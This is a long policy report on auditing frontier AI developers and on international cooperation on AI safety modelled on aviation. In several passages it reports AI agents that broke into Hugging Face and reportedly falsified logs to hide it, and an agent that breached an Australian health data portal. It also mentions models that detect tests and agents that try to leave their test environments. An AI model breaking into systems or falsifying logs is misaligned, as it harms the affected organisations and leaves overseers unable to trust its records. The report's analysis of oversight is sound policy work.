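An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company that made it. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and versions with fewer safeguards for particular customers, and the public product may be the safest of them. A model can also become more dangerous when the developer connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the safeguards around the public version. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

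The paper calls these mistakes "abstraction errors" because the auditor treats one part of the company as if it were the whole. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX, when nobody assessed the sensor, the software and the pilots together.

Auditors would examine a developer's models, computing hardware and management. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that the company never mentioned, much as chlorine purchases could have exposed the false records at Walkerton. To learn about management, auditors would read records of past decisions and ask staff whether anyone can delay a release in practice.

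The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

### What does the auditor take on trust?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an audit's conclusion depends on believing the company. The costs are the group's own rough estimates.

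| Level | Length | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Key systems, samples of records, staff in several departments | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
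| AAL-3 | Several years | Anything in the company, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including chips that someone may have tampered with | Well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer says that it tests every model for hacking ability before release. At AAL-1, the auditors run their own hacking tests on one model and read the company's description of its procedure. At AAL-2, they also repeat some of the company's tests, review the records of the release decision and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they check how the company used its computing power, to see whether it trained a large model without testing it. At AAL-4, they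 assume that the company may have falsified even those records, so they inspect the hardware.

Audits at the first two levels can catch carelessness but will probably miss fraud. TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP, the French implant maker, would rank low on this scale because the auditors relied on the documents PIP chose to show them.

The paper rates the best work its authors knew of at the end of 2025 as AAL-1. One of its few examples is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Outside testers usually examined a model once, under a confidential contract, and rarely looked at how the company made decisions. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 for the most advanced ones, and predicts that AAL-2 will become possible by the middle of 2026.

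AAL-3 and AAL-4 need tools that nobody has finished building. Auditors would need a record of all the company's computing that its staff can't secretly edit, and a way to study the inside of a model without being able to leak it. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has tested a system for this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. The paper's guess was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Those dates look optimistic, because by September 2026 the field still had no agreed standard for even a basic audit.

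Nobody has tested whether the higher levels find more problems, either. They probably do, since auditors see more, but a developer could spend several million dollars a year on an audit that mostly produces paperwork.

### Who would pay?

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds got past their auditors, as warnings against auditors depending on a few large clients. An AI auditor could hardly avoid such dependence, because there are so few frontier developers. A firm with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if it upset one of them.

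At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The lower levels don't require this, though the paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay. One obvious option is a common pool like the one in the Gujarat experiment. Every developer would pay in, and a public body would choose the auditors.

### What does the law require?

American law doesn't yet make any frontier developer hire an outside auditor. By December 2026, governments and companies had produced a mixture of laws, bills and promises:

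| Status | Measure | What it means for audits |
|---|---|---|
| In force | California's SB 53 | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents, but don't need an audit |
| In force | EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate models itself |
| From 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Much like SB 53 |
| From 1 January 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers need an independent audit every year from 2028 |
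| From 1 January 2027 | California's SB 813 | The state will recognise qualified verifiers, but nobody has to hire one |
| Registry due by 1 January 2029 | California's AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state |
| Bill | FRONTIER Act | Developers of frontier models would need reviews by licensed verifiers |
| Promise | White House accord | Six companies agreed to outside auditors |
| Promise | Anthropic's plan | Outside evaluators would work inside the company |

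California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to the Governor of California (2025), it protects whistleblowers, lets companies and the public report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and allows the attorney general to seek penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. For now, the state relies much more on trust than on checking. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen its means of evaluating AI and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

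California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to use one, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer that uses one may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers have some reason to volunteer, because a court can consider an audit if someone later sues over harm from an AI system, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

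From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from selling or carrying out audits of compliance with California's AI laws. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state will be able to remove them from the register. Legislators weakened one safeguard, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job during the audit, so an auditor could treat a company leniently and join it the following week.

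### The first compulsory audits

Illinois was the first state to require audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor once a year. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines large frontier developers as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under that text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

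The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's section on safety frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own published framework. The law specifies which topics the framework must cover, but the developer decides how strict to be on each. A company that promises little can therefore get an excellent report. It's as if each airline wrote its own maintenance manual and the auditor checked only that the mechanics had followed it.

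The developer also redacts whatever it thinks it must to protect trade secrets or security before sending the report to the state. DLA Piper found nothing in the law that explicitly entitles a state body to the full version, so officials might have trouble finding out if a developer cut too much.

The penalties are small. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and a repeat violation up to $3 million. An audit at AAL-2 could easily cost more than the first fine, so a developer that didn't care about its reputation could save money by skipping it.

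### Brussels and Washington

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Unlike a drug maker, which needs the FDA's approval before selling a drug, a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval.

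In the United States, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, members of Congress from opposite parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that it would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought Congress could combine the bill with others in time for a December vote.

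OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* says this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. A developer may sincerely want audits and also prefer one federal law to several state laws.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

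### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that others could verify a slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings.

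The best argument for this plan is that evaluators could notice a problem while the company can still fix it easily. The FAA's engineers learned too little about MCAS because they saw documents and not the design as it changed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that even a million documents are useless to auditors who can't talk to the staff. Evaluators who work inside the company can talk to the staff every day.

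Chiodo still thinks Amodei's plan is naive, because evaluators who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The experience of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA partly supports this worry, although they also depended on Boeing for their pay. Evaluators would be harder to capture if someone other than the AI company paid them and they moved to another company every year or two.

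Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from what the evaluators publish. Amodei says it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. But a finding can be both unfavourable and proprietary, and Anthropic would decide what counted as proprietary. Chiodo thinks a proposal that starts by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since publishing a description of a security hole could help attackers. An outside body could read the full report and decide which cuts to allow.

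Embedded evaluators probably couldn't confirm a slowdown either, because a company could train a model in a data centre they never hear about. To rule this out, they would need a reliable account of all the company's computing, which Brundage and colleagues expect only at AAL-3.

Evaluators on the premises could at least watch how models behave in ordinary work, which would help with models that can detect tests. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it is unlikely to detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so evaluators would have to run tests as well as take samples.

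### Licensed private verifiers

Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, wants governments to license private verifiers that compete for developers' business. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed something similar in 2023. The government decides what result it wants, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and the verifiers work out how to test for it. The FRONTIER Act follows this design.

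Freedman argues that AI changes too quickly for a legislature to write the tests into law. Fathom (2026), in a press release welcoming the bill, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, and that the government could revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. This is an advantage over a fixed list of tests, which developers would soon learn to pass.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy researcher Keller Scholl compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If the agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies were government-certified too, but any punishment for bad ratings was years away, whereas a strict agency lost business at once.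 Scholl expects AI verifiers to apply the minimum standard as quickly and cheaply as possible. He adds that some customers may even prefer a lenient verifier, because they want a developer to focus on new features and wouldn't suffer all the harm from a disaster.

Freedman would presumably reply that a lax verifier loses its licence, but catastrophes are too rare for this to work well. Suppose that a careful verifier's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax one's have a 2% chance. After ten years, the careful verifier has a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99^10) and the lax one has an 82% chance (0.98^10). The government would learn almost nothing from their records until a catastrophe happened. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

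Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient verifier. Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. He seems too pessimistic, because verifiers can compete on accuracy instead of for clients. In Gujarat, auditors who could not choose their clients earned more when their chimney readings were accurate. Scoring the verifiers is the harder problem, because nobody can check a judgement about catastrophic risk by taking a second reading, as they can with a chimney. A second team could still repeat the tests, look for evidence that the first team missed and publish any differences.

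### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours an industry standards body. The people who build frontier models know which tests are informative and which a model can pass by luck, and they can rewrite a standard much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Airlines have a similar body, IATA, which audits them all against the same standards. A shared standard would also let outsiders compare AI developers, which they can't do while each developer writes its own framework.

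The main objection is that the companies would write the rules that restrict them. A body that needs every member's agreement tends to adopt whatever its least careful member accepts. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". In the letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits.

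Excluding the companies' engineers altogether would waste their expertise. SB 813 puts engineers from competing AI companies in working groups with safety experts, but a state agency decides the criteria. This arrangement seems sensible, provided the agency has enough experts of its own to notice when the engineers propose criteria that are too easy to meet.

### Should governments do the auditing?

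A public auditor doesn't lose income when it gives a company a bad report. It can also have legal powers to enter premises, demand records and see secret intelligence about attackers. Public bodies make the final decision in aviation and medicine partly for these reasons. In AI, the British and American institutes have already found problems in models before release.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and are slow to adapt to new kinds of model. They also worry about putting too much power over AI in one institution. An official who wanted to punish a company for political reasons could do a lot of damage with the power to audit it. The argument about experts is strong but not decisive, because private audit firms need the same scarce people and a government could pay higher salaries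 if it thought the work important enough.

A government can keep private auditors honest by repeating some of their audits. If five developers were each audited once a year, a public team could secretly choose one audit to repeat. That would match the 20% of readings that engineering colleges repeated in Gujarat. The team would need full access to the developer and the unredacted report, which Illinois doesn't clearly give its officials.

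### What airline and drug auditors already have

Drug factory inspectors and airline auditors apply detailed standards. Experts wrote these standards after decades of accidents and contaminated medicines, and still revise them. AI auditors mostly judge a developer against its own promises, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

Aviation and medicines regulators can also keep a product off the market. Boeing could not deliver the 737 MAX 10 until the FAA approved it. Illinois's auditors can only report their findings, and the developer may release the model anyway. OpenAI itself decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. An audit might still persuade customers, insurers or a company's board to demand a delay, but that depends on how much of the report they see.

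Qualified auditors are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody else can judge the work done in that role. People with those skills can already work for developers. An audit team also needs specialists in fields such as biology and computer security. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from several firms, with an accreditation scheme to show who is competent. Illinois will need its first auditors a year before California's registry has to open. If the law creates demand faster than the field can train people, some developers will have auditors who don't understand what they are auditing.

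Audit findings about AI also go out of date much faster than those about airlines. An airline's maintenance system may look much the same a year after an audit, while a conclusion about an AI model can become misleading within days or weeks. If a developer replaces its main model every two months, a yearly test of that model describes the current product for at most two months in twelve. Findings about management last longer. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest examining management once or twice a year, reviewing each major training run or release when it happens, and monitoring everyday behaviour automatically. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. Under the earlier text of the Illinois bill, a developer has up to 30 days to publish an audit report after receiving it, and the developer may have changed the model by then.

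## Could countries cooperate on AI safety as they do in aviation?

In 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Audits under American state laws might make such breaches rarer, but Australia has no say in those laws. By contrast, if a foreign airline's carelessness caused harm, Australia could look up ICAO's score for the airline's regulator and stop the airline from landing.

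On 17 September 2026, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, wrote that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's so that people can trust it. Hassan Shahidi, head of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, makes a similar case in The Straits Times article *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. He thinks people adopt a new technology more willingly when they are confident that someone is managing its risks. The aviation industry learned through accidents, and he urges governments to build a safety system for AI without waiting for a catastrophe.

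Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, thinks countries can reach real agreement on global AI rules before the end of this decade. He argues that they can move much faster on AI than they did on aviation because "we already know what the destination looks like". He is partly right, because governments can copy aviation's institutions in a few years. But it also took decades to learn why aircraft crash, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI.

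### Certificates for countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) designed a regime of this kind in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would work in five steps:

1. Countries agree on minimum standards for how a government oversees AI developers.
2. A new International AI Organization checks each country's oversight and certifies those that meet the standards. It certifies countries, not companies or models.
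3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also stop exporting things that AI developers need, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries.
5. A country may have to adopt both bans to get its own certificate, so it can't profit by trading with the countries that others exclude.

The proposal borrows from ICAO and from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. Like ICAO, the proposed body would leave punishment to other governments. It would mostly examine regulators, so it would need access to fewer secrets than an inspector of AI models would.

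The import ban would be hard to enforce. If an engineer in an uncertified country used a local AI model to design a brake pad, a customs officer couldn't tell by looking at it. Chips are easier to control, because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Most of the effect would therefore probably come from the export ban.

The regime would also struggle to punish the countries that matter most. The FAA could downgrade Mexico because Mexican airlines needed American routes. If a group of smaller countries refused to certify the United States, they would have to give up many of the best AI models. Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that any attempt at a global consensus would fail without both the United States and China. He suggested that the two countries start and bring in others later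 through a UN treaty and an agency like ICAO.

Aviation's history suggests that cooperation on AI safety might be able to begin with only one superpower. The Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970, 26 years after other governments signed the Chicago Convention. But the United States had organised the Chicago conference and built many of the world's airliners, so other countries had a strong reason to follow the rules it supported.

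### What exists already

Government AI institutes have worked together since November 2024. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced that their group had changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety". Britain now coordinates the group, and its members now concentrate on how to measure what AI systems do.

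The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run at least three joint tests, mainly to improve testing methods. In the first, members documented how each had tested the same model, then compared how their methods affected the results. The network reports that they also used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to learn how to make testing tools work together.

Small differences in testing method can greatly change the results. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 30%, while one that allows three will report about 66% (1 − 0.7³). A government that didn't know the laboratories allowed different numbers of attempts could think it was reading about two different models.

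The second test, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as the test's leaders. Kenya also took part, and it has an interest in the subject because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Swahili.

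The third joint testing exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes tests of whether agents leak sensitive information, help with fraud or pose cybersecurity risks. Three network members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The network later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces.

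This work is useful, but it is closer to agreeing on how to measure lead in water than to deciding whether the water is safe to drink. The network can't stop a release or require a developer to hand over a model. Neither the United States nor China appears on the organisers' lists of participants in the second and third tests.

Governments have other sources of shared advice. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research on AI's abilities and risks. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Unlike ICAO, none of these can audit a national regulator.

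China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In October 2026, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A UN agency with the power to audit American oversight of AI therefore looks very unlikely while he is in office.

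### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the US (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they announced that the talks would continue and that they would set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which said the next exchange would take place no later than November.

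On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

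*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that China and the US had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue. It is unclear whether it took place. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreeing on such requirements would be a much bigger step than exchanging advice, because each country would then have something specific to enforce.

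Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

### Does every country gain from other countries' safety?

Thailand benefits when Kenya keeps its aircraft safe, because those aircraft fly over Thai homes and carry Thai passengers. Countries have a similar interest in preventing AI accidents abroad, as the breach in Australia shows. Bessent has said that talks between the United States and China could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. An engineered virus would threaten both countries, no matter which country's AI model helped make it.

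But many politicians expect advanced AI to give a country power over others, which safe airlines don't. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen meeting, with SI standing for "super intelligence," his preferred term (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). He has rejected calls from the heads of leading AI companies to slow development, arguing that China could overtake the United States.

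China has its own suspicions. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace and for measures to hold back China's progress, Beijing warned against "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". The safety proposal understandably looked like an attempt to win the race, because it came with a plan to slow only one country's developers.

Tan points out that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, whereas countries disagree about how much priority to give AI safety. They probably disagree least about preventing accidents and terrorism, since no government gains if an AI agent shuts down a hospital by mistake or a terrorist obtains a virus.

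### Can a country keep unsafe AI out?

An aircraft needs a runway, so a government can keep out an airline it doesn't trust. A government can also stop a company from selling an AI model, a power the EU now has. But people can download some models and run them on their own computers, and use others through foreign websites.

Banning sales of an AI model also doesn't stop it from attacking a country from abroad. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, even though Hugging Face had not bought or installed them. By contrast, an airline barred from a country's airspace has little chance of crashing there.

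Control of chips and data centres may be the best substitute for closing a runway, because leading AI developers need so many of them. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. In November 2026 it also tightened rules on Chinese companies' access to such chips through data centres in other countries, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

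Using chip restrictions to gain an advantage in the AI race makes them less useful as a safety penalty. The United States tightened its restrictions days before the Shenzhen summit. If an international body later told countries to stop selling chips to China because China's oversight was poor, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that safety was the real motive. The body would need published criteria and a clear way for a country to regain its supply, which the current restrictions don't offer.

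### Would anyone see the accident?

An airliner crash is hard to hide, and pilots usually can't alter the flight recorder. But an AI agent can break into a computer without its developer or its victim noticing, and it may tamper with the evidence. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to conceal what they had done by falsifying logs.

Shahidi thinks the AI field could learn from ICAO's rule that investigators try to prevent the next accident and don't assign blame. If countries applied ICAO's other investigation rules to the breach in Australia, the Australian government would lead the inquiry. The United States would have a right to comment on the draft report and would send a representative, who could bring advisers from OpenAI. Investigators would study the agent's instructions, its logs and the safeguards that failed, then recommend changes.

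Evidence would be much harder to get after an AI incident than after a plane crash. The country leading a crash inquiry normally has the wreckage but often needs the manufacturer's engineers to help understand it, so each side has something the other needs. After an AI incident, the victim may have only a few traces on its own computers, while the developer has the model and most of the records. The model and records may also contain trade secrets or working methods of attack, which give the developer's government a reason to refuse access.

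Governments would have to settle these matters before an incident. They could agree that developers must preserve certain records, that investigators may read them on the developer's premises, and that a public report may leave out details that would help an attacker. OpenAI let outside organisations investigate the Hugging Face attack, so such access is possible, but a foreign government can't count on every company to volunteer.

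### Can civilian rules leave out the military?

The Chicago Convention covers civil but not military aircraft, which made cooperation possible between countries that were also preparing to fight each other. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act likewise exempts systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and that similar exemptions recur across the 20 jurisdictions it studied.

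A military exemption works less well for AI than for aviation because the civilian and military products may be the same. An army can't easily turn an airliner into a fighter, but a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find flaws in an enemy's software. A detailed safety test of that model would show a rival how good it is at hacking. If governments exempted everything with a military use, they might leave out the most dangerous models.

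Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Neither government has publicly explained which operations it covers, what counts as human involvement or how anyone would check compliance.

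Bessent argues that this promise is separate from competition, so the two countries can keep it while the United States tries to stay ahead. He is right that rivals can accept common limits. But an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is arguably "involved", so the promise may rule out very little until the governments define that word in writing.

### Does rivalry make verification more important?

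Trump's argument against slowing down depends on what he expects China to do. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to delay a new model for three months of safety tests. If both delay, each gets a benefit of 10. If only one delays, it gets nothing, because its rival pulls ahead. A country that releases its model immediately gets 6 whatever the other does, since it saves time but risks an accident.

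If a government thinks there is a chance p that its rival will delay, its expected benefit from delaying is 10p. Delaying is the better choice only if p is above 60%. If two governments each put the chance at 30%, they would both release their models, although each would prefer that both delay. In this situation, distrust is a reason to want verification. If each could confirm that the other was delaying, p would rise and delaying would become the better choice for both.

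Now suppose a country gets 15 if it releases its model while its rival delays, because the winner of the race gains lasting power. Each government then does better by releasing, even if it is sure the other will delay. Verification helps only if cheating also brings a penalty. A penalty above 5 would protect an agreement if cheats were always caught, but it would have to be above 10 if they were caught half the time.

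People who think the winner takes everything will therefore see less hope in verification than people who mainly fear accidents. But even they should want to know what the other side is doing, because they could not rely on an unverified promise.

Tan compares the problem to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their strategic nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. Satellites could count missile silos, so the two countries didn't have to trust each other completely. Satellites can also find large data centres, but their images can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or recommending films. Inspectors would need reliable records of the computing itself, which Brundage and colleagues expect only at their higher levels of audit. Governments that want a verified agreement in a few years would have to fund the tools for producing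 these records now.

### What can countries do without a treaty?

Shared test methods are the easiest place to start, because each country can adopt them and still make its own decisions. Drug regulators already do this through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). AI institutes could agree on how many attempts a model gets at each task, which tools it may use and how to report the results. They could keep the most dangerous test material, such as questions about making viruses, in a few secure laboratories.

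Governments could then rely on one another's evaluations. A country with no biologists to test AI models might use a British result, as a small medicines regulator may use a foreign inspection report. It would have to check that British testers had examined the same version of the model with the same safeguards, since a later update could make the result useless. It would also have to test anything the British had left out, such as how the model behaves in the country's own language. If every country relied on one laboratory, a mistake there would affect all of them.

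Dennis Yap, who runs the Singaporean start-up AI Seer, thinks Singapore could become the neutral place for testing the world's AI because both the United States and China trust it. Singapore has offered a set of testing tools called AI Verify since 2022 and has its own AI safety institute. Its neutrality would help, but developers and their governments may still be unwilling to send unreleased models there, which would limit Singapore to testing models that the public can already use.

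Companies can share safety information too, even when their governments are on bad terms. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, aviation professor James Higgins describes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which American airlines, unions and government agencies formed in 1997. Its members decided not to compete on safety and to share their data. Analysts now study records from ordinary flights to spot trouble early, such as aircraft approaching a runway too fast.

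Higgins suggests an AI version, with a button that lets users report unsafe answers to both the developer and a shared organisation. The organisation would probably receive a flood of complaints about wrong answers. Reports of near misses from developers' own staff might be more useful, such as when an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails. Other developers could then check whether their barriers have the same gap. Developers would need some confidence that a competitor or a prosecutor wouldn't use their reports against them.

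The planned alert channel between the United States and China is a more urgent test of cooperation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise officials may have nothing to pass on. The governments must then agree on when to notify each other, and find technical staff to do it. Triolo thinks one likely reason for an alert is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

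Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts, but they would come after the damage. Triolo's would give earlier warnings and more false alarms, and might reveal more about each country's models. The governments could use both. Technicians would send each other routine reports of break-ins, and senior officials would call each other immediately about anything that threatens lives. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

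In mid-November, the US and Chinese governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before they face an emergency. They could start by sending each other practice alerts. An official who receives a real warning has to decide quickly whether it describes an accident or covers up an attack, which will be easier if she has dealt with the sender before.
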